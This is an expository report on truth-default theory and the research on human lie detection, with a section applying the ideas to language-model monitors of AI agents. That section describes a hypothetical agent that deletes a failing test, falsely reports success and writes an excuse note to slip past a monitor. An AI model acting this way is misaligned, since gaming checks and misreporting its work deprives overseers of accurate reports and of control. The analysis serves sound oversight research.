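# Truth-default theory and the acceptance of excuses for contradictions, by people and by AI monitors

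## What is the truth-default?

Truth-default theory is an account of how people deceive one another and detect deception. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed it from a long series of lie-detection experiments. Its central idea is that people presume that what they hear is honest without considering whether it is. The theory is about human conversation, but whether AI systems do something similar is now a question too, because developers use some of them to monitor others.

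A small office incident illustrates most of what truth-default theory has to explain. On Monday a colleague says she sent a client the quarterly figures on Friday. On Tuesday the client writes that nothing has arrived. The colleague explains that the attachment was large and the mail server must have held it back. She sends the figures again, and nobody checks the server's log or mentions the matter again.

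Three claims about what happened there are easy to confuse. First, people rarely consider that someone might be lying. On Monday, nobody in the office weighed whether the colleague was telling the truth. Second, something has to bring the possibility to mind. Levine calls such an event a trigger, and the client's message could have been one. Third, people often accept an explanation afterwards, even one that the speaker could have made up on the spot.

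Any of these could hold without the others. A tax inspector may spend all day considering, unprompted, whether people are lying and still accept a weak explanation. Someone else may go years without doubting a spouse and then, after one discovery, believe nothing the spouse says. So an experiment showing that people seldom think about lying doesn't show how they will respond to an excuse.

### Presuming honesty and judging it

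The truth-default is the state in which a listener takes a message as honest without considering whether it might be a lie. Levine published this definition and the theory's others in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*. Targow, a defence lawyer, submitted the whole article to the Supreme Court of California in a murder appeal (*Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, 2020). Targow complained that the jurors had heard a key prosecution witness before any opening statement from the defence, and so had no context in which to doubt her answers while she gave them.

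Targow had passive belief in mind. On this argument, the jurors believed the witness's answers without examining them, because nothing had prompted them to. In an active judgement, the listener has asked whether the person is being honest and decided that they are. Levine moves readers from passive belief to active judgement in *When to believe lies*, an essay for a general audience. Levine mentions having written a book on the subject, then remarks that until that sentence most readers will not have wondered whether this was true. Most still believe it afterwards, but they have now briefly considered that it might be false.

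The idea has older roots. The psychologist Dan Gilbert proposed that people first believe incoming information and that rejecting it takes a further mental act. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners make sense of talk by presuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. Levine's 2014 article cites both as consistent with a presumption of honesty that operates before any reflection.

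Truth-bias, which is easily confused with the truth-default, is the share of judged messages that people call honest, whether or not they are. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that this share has always been above one half in his own research. When half of the messages are lies, a share above one half means that the judge leans towards belief. The truth-default is one possible cause of that lean, but being asked "truth or lie?" after every message prompts participants to consider whether they are being lied to, so these experiments measure active judgements. Levine therefore expects truth-bias to be much higher in ordinary life, where nobody asks that question.

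The opposite tendency, lie-bias, is to judge more messages to be lies than the sample contains. Levine says that none of his own data have ever shown it. Other researchers have studied people whose work might teach them to expect lies. Both tendencies have to be judged against the base rate, which is the actual proportion of messages that are lies. A listener who believes 95 out of 100 messages seems credulous if 50 are lies, but about right if only five are.

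### Contradictions and excuses

A contradiction here means a clash between two things a speaker has said, or between what the speaker said and other evidence. In Levine's terms, a story lacks *coherence* if its parts do not fit together and *correspondence* if it does not fit the facts. The colleague's story lacked correspondence because it did not match the client's empty inbox.

That did not make her a liar. In the 2014 definitions, deception means misleading someone intentionally, knowingly or purposefully, and honest communication need not be accurate. If she pressed "send" on Friday and went home, her statement on Monday was honest even though nothing arrived. A contradiction shows that something is wrong with the account but not whether the speaker meant to mislead, so an excuse can explain it as an honest mistake.

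An excuse is an explanation, true or false, that makes a contradiction compatible with honesty. This report uses the word without its everyday suggestion that the explanation is a poor one, so "the server held it back" is an excuse whether or not that is true.

The 2014 article describes suspicion as a state of suspended judgement, somewhere between passive belief and a firm conclusion that someone lied. According to the theory, people do not stay in this state indefinitely, which would explain why the office let the matter drop. If they find enough evidence of deceit, they conclude that the speaker lied. If they do not, they may remain suspicious for a while, but they eventually return to the truth-default. If evidence clears the speaker, they actively judge that the speaker was honest.

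The colleague's excuse fits awkwardly into this scheme. A server log showing a blocked attachment would clear her, but her own remark about the server is just another message from the person whose honesty was in question. A listener who presumes honesty may well presume it of the excuse too. An observer can't distinguish a listener who weighed the excuse and found it convincing from one who got tired of wondering. The theory allows for both, but it does not specify how good an excuse must be or how often a bad one will be accepted. Of the three claims about the office, the theory is least definite about the one on accepting explanations.

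Malcolm Gladwell's popular account, *Talking to Strangers*, brought Levine's work to a large readership but puts it more strongly. According to a passage in LitCharts' *Truth-Default Theory Quotes in Talking to Strangers*, people leave the truth-default only when the case against their first assumption is definitive and they can no longer explain their doubts away. Levine's own version has two thresholds. It takes less doubt to start wondering than to conclude that someone lied, so a person can leave the truth-default long before the case is definitive. Gladwell also describes listeners explaining away their own doubts, whereas in the office the speaker did it for them. Whether that makes acceptance more likely would need to be tested.

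### From flaw to default

The term "truth-bias" is much older than "truth-default". Levine credits it to Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who used it in a 1986 paper on deception in developing relationships. They treated the bias as a distortion that interfered with catching lies.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls being McCornack's research assistant when McCornack wondered whether warning people that they might hear lies would counteract truth-bias. The two ran the experiment and published it in 1990. The warning reduced the bias, but even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief.

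At the time, Levine took this as a sign of lazy or faulty thinking, and as the main reason people detect lies so badly. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* describes how Levine gradually came to a radically different view, that the tendency to believe is useful and usually leads to correct conclusions. This change was partly due to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii, who saw that people who tend to believe others will be right about truths more often than about lies. This pattern is now called the veracity effect. A warning makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and the gain and loss roughly cancel. It then became clear that the mix of truths and lies in an experiment could affect how accurate people appeared. Most experimenters used equal numbers of each, but a tendency to believe that does badly on that mix might do very well on a different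 one.

Levine's view changed before the theory's name did. In June 2009 the National Communication Association (2009) published a notice from Levine's laboratory, then at Michigan State University, announcing a forthcoming "Truth-Bias Theory". Levine later replaced "bias" with "default" at the suggestion of the psychologist Torsten Reimer, partly because "bias" sounds like a fault and "default" describes the idea better. Levine presented outlines at conferences from November 2012, and the 2014 article set out the theory as 14 linked propositions. The full statement came in the book *Duped*, which the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where Levine then taught, dates to the autumn of 2019. In the book's summary, Levine says that truth-bias "is not really a bias after all".

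### Why Levine thinks the default useful

Part of Levine's argument is that checking everything would take too much effort. If nobody could presume that others were honest, people would have to assess every piece of information before using it, and they would get stuck in uncertainty. Learning from others and working with them both depend on accepting most of what they say without checking it.

The rest is arithmetic. Park and Levine published a simple model in 2001:

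accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

In an invented example, one listener believes everything, while a more sceptical listener recognises 80% of truths and 60% of lies. If half the messages are lies, the believer is right 50% of the time and the sceptic 70%. If only 5% are lies, the believer is right 95% of the time and the sceptic 79%, because the sceptic wrongly doubts many honest people. The two listeners are equally accurate when a quarter of the messages are lies. Levine holds that lying is much rarer in ordinary life than in the laboratory. If he is right, the believer is usually more accurate.

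One objection is that if people evolved the ability to deceive, they should also have evolved the ability to detect deception. Levine's 2014 article answers that deterrence is more efficient than detection. Parents teach children not to lie, and the major religions and most legal systems forbid it. If a group punishes the liars it eventually discovers, its members can reasonably believe people in the meantime. On this view, the benefits of believing others outweigh the harm from the occasional successful lie, for both the individual and the group.

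The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it only supports believing most messages when most are honest. A listener who consciously reasoned "people mostly tell the truth, so this is probably true" would do just as well, so only the effort of checking gives a reason for the presumption to be passive. The deterrence explanation is plausible, but Levine's examples are broad observations about human societies, which support it less strongly than the experiments support other parts of the theory.

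The formula also treats all mistakes as equal, which Levine does not. He recommends trust where most messages are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is common or especially damaging. The low base rate of lies also applies only to messages in general, and lies may be much more common among messages that have already clashed with the evidence. The colleague's statement on Monday deserved the ordinary presumption of honesty, and her explanation on Tuesday may have deserved it too, but the general rarity of lying is not enough to show that it did.

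### Language models as judges and monitors

Levine has begun to apply the theory to AI. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) opens with students who used references that an AI system had invented, and with experiments in which AI had to detect deception. The students are a familiar case of the truth-default, except that the speaker is a machine, whereas in the experiments the machine is the listener.

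A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to its input. When used as a judge, it receives some material and a question about it, such as whether a witness is lying or which of two answers is better, and returns a verdict. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run a command, change a file or send an email, often over many steps with no person watching each one. A monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reviews what the agent says and does and flags some of it. It typically receives a record of the agent's work and instructions about what to look for, and returns a score. A high score may send the case to a person or stop the action. "Overseer" is a broader term for anyone or anything with the job of checking another's conduct.

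Suppose a company tells an AI agent to repair a program until it passes all its tests. The agent deletes a test that keeps failing, reports that all tests pass, and adds a note that the deleted test was out of date. Deleting the test contradicts the agent's task, which was to repair the program, and the note is an excuse for the contradiction. The excuse may be true, because programmers do remove obsolete tests. A monitor that flags every such deletion will raise many false alarms, and the people who receive them may stop paying attention. But if the monitor accepts every plausible note, an agent that cheats only has to write one, which it can do with little effort because it produces much of the record that the monitor reads.

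A monitor told to look for deception is not in the truth-default in the strict sense, because its instructions have already raised the possibility. Its nearest human counterparts are the participants in the 1990 study who were warned that they might hear lies and still leaned towards belief. Only tests on language models can settle whether they lean the same way. Levine expects people to lean towards belief because of upbringing, cooperation and evolution. None of these reasons applies directly to language models, although a model trained on human writing could have picked up the habit from it.

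The argument that the truth-default is useful also doesn't apply well to AI monitors. If an agent behaves properly in 999 actions out of 1,000, a monitor that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time by the Park–Levine formula, but it misses the one action it was there to catch. A person who believes a false excuse usually loses an argument or some money, and may learn from it. Copies of one monitor may check thousands of agents, and an excuse that gets past one copy has a good chance of getting past the rest.

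## How often do people suspect a lie?

Most listeners, unlike an AI monitor, have no instructions to look for deception. Researchers who want to know how often listeners suspect a lie without being prompted can't ask them, because the question itself makes them think of lying. Yet for decades, deception researchers played people a series of statements and asked them to mark each one as a truth or a lie.

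### When nobody asks

One way to avoid the problem is to ask people what they are thinking without mentioning honesty. Clare's (2014) dissertation, *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, which Levine supervised, describes two such experiments. In one, 72 people watched recorded interviews in which speakers talked about their own lives, and wrote down their thoughts. Some did this before filling in the usual form, which asks whether the speaker is telling the truth, and the others did it afterwards. Coders then looked for any thought that mentioned honesty. People who listed their thoughts first mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the answers they heard, compared with 23.93% for those who filled in the form first.

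In the other experiment, 68 participants each interviewed someone who was secretly working with the researchers, and gave their responses aloud. When participants reported their thoughts before being asked about honesty, they mentioned honesty for fewer than 1% of answers, so few that Clare could not rule out a true figure of zero. When the question about honesty came first, they mentioned it for 8.46%. The live figures may be lower because people who are busy asking questions have less attention to spare, or because it is awkward to say aloud that someone might be lying.

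If anything, these percentages overstate suspicion, because the coders also counted thoughts that the speaker seemed sincere. The subtitle of Clare and Levine's journal article, *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019), mentions the "low frequency" of unprompted assessments.

Clare found no clear evidence that listeners are more suspicious when they have something at stake. In the study, 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview with another student. Some heard that she was applying to be a research assistant, which would hardly affect them. Others heard that she wanted a seat on an undergraduate advisory board, and they rated the outcome as more important to them. This second group wrote down an average of 0.81 thoughts about her honesty, compared with 0.72 in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

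Clare also told some of the students that the applicant might be somewhat deceptive and that they should try to tell whether she was lying. These students averaged 1.17 thoughts about honesty, compared with 0.57 among students who weren't told this. The increase was real but small for people told to look for lies, given that the average student listed about seven relevant thoughts. Across the experiment, 59.1% of students wrote something about the applicant's honesty and 59.7% wrote something about her low-cut blouse.

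One result in the same dissertation fits less well. The students also rated how far they had considered the applicant's honesty, and even those without instructions averaged 5.26 out of 7, meaning they mostly agreed they had considered it. These ratings were only weakly related to the thoughts they had listed. Perhaps the scale prompted students to claim a doubt they had never had. Or perhaps they had briefly wondered and did not think it worth writing down, in which case the truth-default is less absolute than Levine's definition makes it. Clare took both possibilities seriously and suggested that future researchers might do best to devise a new measure from scratch.

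Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore moved from interviews to online video, showing each participant one of six clips. These included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of such a report. They then searched the participants' listed thoughts for words connected with deception. Only the satire prompted much disbelief, and some viewers accepted even that. The search would miss disbelief expressed in other words, such as "oh, come on". Still, the low level of disbelief in the political speeches is notable because many people say they distrust politicians.

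The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes a trivia game in which Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University gave participants a chance to cheat and then questioned them about it. A participant and a partner answer ten very hard questions, such as who discovered X-rays, for a cash prize. The experimenter puts a stack of banknotes in front of each player and removes one for every wrong answer. Partway through, the experimenter takes a phone call and leaves the room for an emergency, with the answers in a folder within easy reach. The partner suggests cheating, but drops the idea if the participant is unwilling. Afterwards, an interviewer asks each player separately, on camera, whether they cheated.

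Levine designed the game to collect realistic lies and honest denials for other people to judge. But the partner works for the laboratory, so the participant is also being lied to from the moment they meet. Levine says that participants "almost never" suspect planted partners in general, and that accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". He bases this on his experience as an experimenter rather than a measured rate, and some participants may have had doubts but kept quiet. The lack of suspicion is still striking in the trivia game, because the partner openly proposes to deceive the experimenter. Participants then have good reason to think the partner is willing to cheat, but apparently do not wonder who the partner really is.

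### When someone has to judge

People suspect a lie far more often when they must answer "truth or lie?" Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, most of them college students. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and less than a minute long. The judges had no lie detectors or special training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

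That average combines 61% accuracy on truths with only 48% on lies, a difference known as the veracity effect, which Park had predicted from truth-bias. Judges called about 57% of all messages honest and the other 43% lies. In Clare's recorded interviews, honesty came up for fewer than 5% of answers before anyone had asked about it. The tasks differ, so the 43% and 5% figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by details of method. It supports Levine's expectation that people are more trusting when nobody asks about honesty.

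Bond and DePaulo saw some value in 54% accuracy. Relative to the variation between judges, the ability to tell lies from truths was a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. That ability is still poor for practical purposes. When judges in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths called a message a lie, they were right 56% of the time.

Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across separate groups of judges, but much of that spread came from small samples. Groups that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the groups differed mainly in how readily they called something a lie, and much less in discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths.

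Warnings seem to affect the same readiness to doubt. A 2011 experiment by Rachel Kim and Levine tested whether suspicion has, in the words of its title, an "optimal level or opposing effects". If there were an optimal level, a moderately suspicious judge would outperform both a trusting one and a very suspicious one. Levine reports that suspicion instead had opposing effects, making judges better at spotting lies but worse at recognizing truths by roughly the same amount.

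Suspicion can also make people doubt more honest speakers without helping them catch more lies. Levine's laboratory had some participants watch *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading people's expressions and gestures. According to the National Communication Association, these viewers then caught no more lies than people who had watched a different crime drama or nothing at all, but they doubted more of the honest interviewees.

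Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) got a more extreme result in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*. Participants they had made distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which is much worse than guessing. Stel and colleagues attribute this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that liars avoid eye contact. Levine objects that such signs are merely uninformative, so relying on them should bring a judge down to chance. A judge would fall far below chance only by using signs that reliably pointed the wrong way.

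Levine suspects that the speakers were unusual. An experiment that happens to include several honest people who are awkward and look shifty, or several smooth liars, can make any judge do badly. Stel and colleagues, however, found the effect again in a second study. Still, hundreds of other results average slightly above chance, and two experiments are weak evidence that distrust makes people less accurate than chance.

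### What happens when lies are rare

In Bond and DePaulo's review, half the messages were lies for 343 of the 384 groups of judges. A judge's overall accuracy depends on that share. The Park–Levine formula calculates overall accuracy by weighting accuracy on truths and on lies by how common each is. With half lies, the average judge scores 0.5 × 61.3% (truths) + 0.5 × 47.6% (lies), or about 54%. To calculate the same judge's score in ordinary life, we would need to know how often people lie there.

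The most detailed answer comes from a diary study that UAB publicised. Kim Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan followed 632 people for 91 days and collected reports of 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Lies made up 7% of participants' total communication, and almost 90% of them were little white lies. The daily average is close to earlier figures. *Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota et al., 2010) cites estimates from 0.59 to 1.96 lies a day and reports an average of 1.65 from its own survey.

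At a 7% lie rate, the average judge scores 0.93 × 61.3% + 0.07 × 47.6%, or about 60%. Someone who believes everything scores 93% but catches no lies. The table also includes a judge made more suspicious by a warning. For illustration, this judge's accuracy is set ten percentage points below the average judge's on truths and ten points above it on lies.

| Listener | Accuracy when 50% are lies | Accuracy when 7% are lies | Share of lies caught |
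|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| Average judge after a warning (invented) | 54% | 52% | 58% |
| Someone who believes everything | 50% | 93% | 0% |

The warning made no difference in the laboratory, but it lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points when lies are rare. Someone who believes every message is more accurate than the average judge whenever fewer than about 45% of messages are lies.

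Out of 1,000 messages at the 7% rate, 70 are lies. The average judge would catch about 33 of them but wrongly doubt about 360 of the 930 honest messages, so only about one accusation in twelve would be right. Someone who made accusations on that basis would struggle to keep a job or a friendship. A person who believed every message would be right 93% of the time but would miss all 70 lies. If the diary figures hold, seven or eight of those are more than white lies, and they may be the ones that matter.

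The calculation assumes that the mix of truths and lies doesn't affect how accurately people judge either. It might, since someone who keeps hearing lies could grow warier. But Levine lists a 2006 paper reporting a formal test, and its title describes accuracy as "a predictable linear function" of the base rate (the mix of truths and lies), as the formula requires.

The 7% figure is less secure. It depends on people noticing their own lies and admitting to them, although Serota and Levine (2014) cite other researchers' work in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. The figure is also an average over very different people. About three-quarters of the diarists consistently told few lies, and a few prolific liars told most of the total. A listener who deals mainly with one of the prolific liars hears lies much more often, so if they believed everything, they would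 be right less than 93% of the time.

The diarists were also recruits from a university department that offered course credit, and students supplied much of the other evidence too. They are young and have little reason to expect a trick in a laboratory run by their own university. Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024) looked beyond students in *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*. They used survey data from 116,914 people in the United States and found that most felt trusted by others, though men, members of minorities and people with less education or income were less likely to feel so. People can misjudge whether others trust them, and the survey did not measure how often listeners have doubts. Still, the results suggest that a rate of suspicion measured on students listening to other students may be too low for some speakers.

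### How lies come to light

If people seldom suspect a lie when they hear it and judge poorly when asked, they must discover most of the lies they discover in some other way. In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they detected it. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) summarises the answers. Most students had relied on information from a third person, physical evidence, a clash with what they already knew, or a confession, rather than the speaker's face or voice. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the truth had typically come out hours, weeks or months later.

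Other researchers have mostly found the same. When Masip and Sánchez pooled four studies, 82% of the clues people reported came from outside the speaker's behaviour and 17% came from the behaviour. A later study by the same pair did not find this difference, so the proportion may depend on whom researchers ask and how.

This method relies on memory, and people may forget minor lies or simplify the story of how they discovered a major one. For ten weeks, Sánchez and colleagues therefore had students fill in an online form each time they believed they had discovered a lie. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 41 of these (61%) without suspecting anything beforehand. In these cases, 48 of the 58 clues came from something other than the speaker's behaviour, and the most common was evidence that contradicted the lie.

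The students had suspected the other 26 lies first and then tried to check. About a third of the methods they used involved watching how the speaker behaved or trying to provoke a reaction, so people do look for signs of lying once they are suspicious. The methods they found most useful mostly involved outside information.

The students in this study discovered lies faster than Park's results might suggest, detecting 43% of them within ten minutes of hearing them. The rest came to light later, but "most lies are discovered long afterwards" is too strong a summary, at least for small lies that people record on a form but would otherwise forget. The study had only 25 participants, 19 of them women, so none of these percentages is precise. Nobody checked whether the reported lies were actually lies. The students were very confident, but wrongly accusing a friend would have counted as a successful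 detection.

Keeping a diary does not solve the larger difficulty, which is that nobody can report a lie they have not discovered. Such lies are probably the majority. Stel and colleagues cite research to that effect, and a crude comparison points the same way. The 25 students noticed fewer than three lies each in ten weeks. The 632 diarists admitted to about two a day, or some 140 over the same period. If the students were hearing lies at anything like that rate, they noticed about one in 50. (The two groups are different, and the students reported only lies told to them in person, so the real share could be several times higher and still be small.)

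This matters especially for lies that run into a contradiction. The studies include cases in which evidence led the listener to conclude that the speaker had lied, but they leave out every case in which the listener accepted the liar's explanation for similar evidence. A listener who believed that the mail server had failed, for example, would have no lie to report.

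## What triggers suspicion?

The same evidence can expose a lie in one office and pass without remark in another. When the client wrote that nothing had arrived, someone could have begun to doubt the colleague, but nobody did. Truth-default theory therefore has to explain which events make a listener wonder about honesty. Levine's 2014 article names five kinds of trigger, which the office example can illustrate:

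- *An apparent motive to lie.* The colleague had promised the figures by Friday and would be in trouble if she had forgotten them.
- *A manner that seems dishonest.* She hesitates and looks away while she explains.
- *A message that does not hang together.* She says she sent the figures from her desk, then mentions that she spent Friday at home.
- *A message that conflicts with known facts.* The client's inbox is empty.
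- *A warning from someone else.* A co-worker remarks that she has covered up missed deadlines before.

Levine leaves the list open, so other events may count too.

Some of these triggers are much better than others at picking out liars. Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair ran three experiments on motive, in which people believed almost every confession but doubted denials more often. Few people have an obvious reason to confess to something they didn't do, but anyone accused has a reason to deny it, even if they are innocent. An apparent motive therefore makes people suspect honest people as well as liars.

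In eight experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a person's overall manner strongly affected whether others thought them honest, but had little to do with whether they were. Levine calls smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers "mismatched" because their manner doesn't fit their honesty. A listener who becomes suspicious only when someone seems shifty will therefore suspect many awkward truth-tellers and few smooth liars.

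Contradictions are more informative. According to the 2014 article, a contradiction with outside facts is generally more useful than one within the story, which makes sense because a careful liar can keep a story consistent but can't control what is in the client's inbox. An excuse also addresses contradictions more directly than it addresses other triggers. The colleague can give a reason for the empty inbox, but she can't explain away the fact that she would benefit from being believed.

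### From trigger to verdict

The 2014 article sets out what should happen next, in this order:

1. A trigger occurs. It may come at the time of the message or long afterwards.
2. If the trigger is strong enough, or several together are, doubt passes the suspicion threshold and the listener leaves the truth-default, at least for a while.
3. The listener examines the message, searches memory for anything relevant and may look for new evidence.
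4. If the evidence of deceit passes a second, higher threshold, the listener concludes that the speaker lied. If not, suspicion eventually gives way to belief, with or without evidence that clears the speaker.

An excuse can act at either threshold. Suppose the colleague had written on Friday, "It's a huge file, so tell me if it doesn't reach you." The client's message on Tuesday would then have fitted what she had said, and probably nobody would have suspected her. Because she didn't write that, she has to offer the excuse after the contradiction has appeared, perhaps to people who are already suspicious. It may still work without proving her honest, because it only has to keep the evidence below the second threshold until people stop thinking about the matter.

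The 2014 article lists motive, manner, outside warnings and both kinds of contradiction as triggers of suspicion and again as evidence for the final judgement, so the same fact can count twice. Someone who became suspicious because the colleague feared trouble may later treat that fear as evidence that she lied, without having learned anything new.

The evidence for the sequence is weaker than the evidence for the triggers. Experiments show that warnings, visible motives and a dishonest manner all reduce truth-bias, but they would also do so if doubt grew gradually, with no threshold. A threshold implies that a weak trigger has almost no effect and a slightly stronger trigger has a large effect. To detect this jump, researchers would have to follow individual listeners from moment to moment.

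### Suspicion during a phone scam

Armstrong, Jones and Siami Namin's *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks* came closer to this than most laboratory studies do. Vishing is phishing by telephone. They based eight scripts on real scam calls that had succeeded. Twenty-four people read the scripts a sentence or two at a time and rated the speaker's honesty after each piece, on a scale from 1 to 6 with 3.5 as neutral. In four of the calls, the caller eventually asked for something plainly sensitive, such as a password or a PIN. In the other four, the request looked harmless. One caller, for example, asked a receptionist for a manager's name to address an invoice.

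Readers trusted the callers at first, rating their honesty at an average of 5.08 out of 6 in the sensitive calls and 5.53 in the harmless-looking ones. In the sensitive calls, the average fell to 2.45 before the caller had asked for anything, and the request reduced it further, to 1.86. In the harmless-looking calls, the request barely changed the average, which was 5.08 just before it and 5.09 during it. One of those callers persuaded a technical support worker to open a web page that gave the caller access to the company's network. At that moment, readers rated the caller's honesty at 5.69.

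Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the sensitive calls fell early because the callers' stories were strange. One caller claimed that the target's computer system was down, although the target hadn't noticed anything wrong. The same caller had opened by asking whether the target was having a bad day, and readers rated that first line only 3.81, perhaps because it seemed unfriendly. Levine's list includes an unfriendly manner, though not by that name, but it includes a strange situation only if that counts as a conflict with what the listener knows of the world.

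Readers' trust partly recovered in the three calls that continued past the sensitive request. The average rating rose from 2.70 to 3.15, which is close to neutral, but the rise narrowly missed the researchers' corrected threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.034, when they required 0.025). It came from only two of the calls, in which the callers explained why a problem had arisen or why the target needed a new passcode. In the third, the caller supplied a security code, and the rating fell from 4.18 to 3.94. Every reader saw the explanations, so it is unknown whether ratings would have risen without them. The result is only weak evidence that excuses restore some belief.

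Armstrong and colleagues also read any average above 3.5 as a sign of the truth-default. These ratings can't show that under Levine's definition, because the researchers had told readers that some speakers might be deceitful and then asked about honesty every few lines. The high opening ratings instead show that readers were truth-biased even after a warning and while actively judging honesty. A real bank calling about suspicious payments would have an equally strange story to tell, but all eight calls were scams, so the study can't show whether readers would have doubted honest callers just as much.

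### Knowing enough to notice

A contradiction can make people suspicious only if they know enough to see it. Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw tested the value of such knowledge in ten experiments, published in 2010 as "Content in Context". Some judges received background information about the situation the speaker was discussing. For interviews about a crime, this could include where the crime happened and what the thief took.

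Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a summary from a company that trains interrogators, reports that judges with useful context performed better than chance. It quotes the researchers as explaining that they varied only the background information in all but one experiment, so the speakers' behaviour, which was the same for all judges, could not account for the result. According to Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), Levine said that context had raised accuracy to as much as 75% in several recent experiments, compared with the usual average of 54%. Levine also cited a 2001 study in which students scored close to chance on most interviews but 69% on interviews about issues at their own university.

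These are large improvements by the standards of lie-detection research, but even at 75%, the top of the range, judges get one case in four wrong. Judges also have to remember the knowledge when they need it. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, notes that context helped only when the researchers encouraged judges to attend to it.

Blair and colleagues cited Solomon Asch's conformity experiments as an example. In these, people working for the researcher posed as participants and gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. The real participants took them for fellow volunteers, though anyone who knew the experiment's purpose could easily have recognized the deception.

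Context matters for excuses in the same way. An office worker who knows that the mail server rejects large files with an immediate error message will see that the colleague's explanation doesn't fit, but it sounds fine to a newcomer.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Levine acknowledges a debt to Dan Gilbert, who makes a stronger claim about belief than truth-default theory does. Gilbert's view, often called "Spinozan" after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, is that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that even a warning can't prevent this. But in Levine's theory, a warning may make someone suspicious before the speaker says anything.

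Street reviews several findings that count against Gilbert's view. People can sometimes process a denial, such as "the eagle is not in the sky", faster than the matching affirmation, and without trying to. People who feel distrustful quickly think of things that conflict with what they are hearing. Nadarevic and Erdfelder argued that the evidence for Gilbert's view comes from situations in which people know nothing about the topic and the statements tell them little, so their belief may be only a guess.

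These findings make it hard to argue that belief always comes first. They also count against truth-default theory, but only if the theory holds that disbelief takes more effort than belief. In 2015, Street found the theory unclear on this. Levine was more definite in 2021, writing that suspicion, doubt and distrust "require activation and cognitive effort".

If disbelief takes effort, people who are busy with another mental task should find it harder to disbelieve. In a 1997 experiment that Street cites, Millar and Millar made people suspicious and gave some of them such a task. The busy participants should have called fewer messages lies, but they called slightly more, a difference that could have been due to chance. Levine could reply that becoming suspicious is what takes effort, and the experimenters had already made the participants suspicious. The result is harder for Gilbert to explain,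 because he holds that each rejection takes effort of its own.

### Belief as an informed guess

Street's alternative, the adaptive lie detector account (ALIED), assumes no default. It divides the information available to a listener into two kinds. *Individuating* information, such as a confession or a receipt, bears on the particular statement. *Context-general* information, such as "Wayne rarely lies" or "salespeople often lie to me", applies across many statements. According to ALIED, people rely on individuating information when it is good and otherwise make an informed guess from context-general information.

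Street expects a simple linear model to capture this trade-off. One version would be:

judged chance of honesty = (w × what this statement's evidence suggests) + ((1 − w) × what the listener expects in general)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the quality of the evidence. Suppose, for example, that the evidence suggests an 80% chance that a statement is honest, but the listener expects only 30% of such statements to be honest. With strong evidence (w = 0.9), the result is 75%, and the listener believes the speaker. With weak evidence (w = 0.1), the result is 35%, and the listener doesn't.

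On Street's account, truth-bias appears in most experiments because most people have learned that others are usually honest, and because a stranger's face and voice reveal little. Where people expect lies, the same process should produce lie-bias just as easily. Street cites studies of police officers as an example. Street also predicts that such listeners will become more accurate as lies become more common, the opposite of what the Park–Levine formula gives for people who lean towards belief.

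One experiment fairly directly supports the idea that people are guessing. Street and Daniel Richardson let some judges answer "unsure" and made others choose between "truth" and "lie". The judges who had to choose leaned towards belief, and those who could answer "unsure" did so less. If the bias came entirely from a settled presumption of honesty, adding the "unsure" option should not have weakened it. But both groups knew that they were judging honesty, so we can learn little from the experiment about the passive state that gives truth-default theory its name.

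Beliefs about how common lying is also seem to matter outside the laboratory. In *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, Helm studied how people evaluate allegations of sexual offences and found that their beliefs about what share of such reports are false influenced their legal decisions, as ALIED predicts. A juror who overestimates that share may disbelieve an honest complainant before hearing any detail.

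ALIED also has trouble explaining some results. In a 2013 study by Charles Bond and colleagues, judges who knew only whether a speaker had an incentive to lie were almost perfectly accurate, because in that experiment the incentive reliably showed who was lying. When the judges could also see how the speaker behaved, accuracy fell to just under 80%. They had let weak evidence dilute conclusive evidence, which does not seem adaptive. Street replies that ALIED does not cover how people combine several pieces of individuating information. Warnings are also hard for ALIED to explain, since they often reduce truth-bias without producing lie-bias. Street suggests that people may be averaging the warning with their lifelong experience that others are mostly honest.

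### Is "trigger" just a name for whatever came first?

Street mainly objects that truth-default theory describes more than it predicts. Because its list of triggers is open-ended, anything that leads to a judgement of lying can count as one. For example, a defender of the theory could say that the belief "many of these reports are false" was the trigger for Helm's jurors, and the theory would fit whatever the jurors decided.

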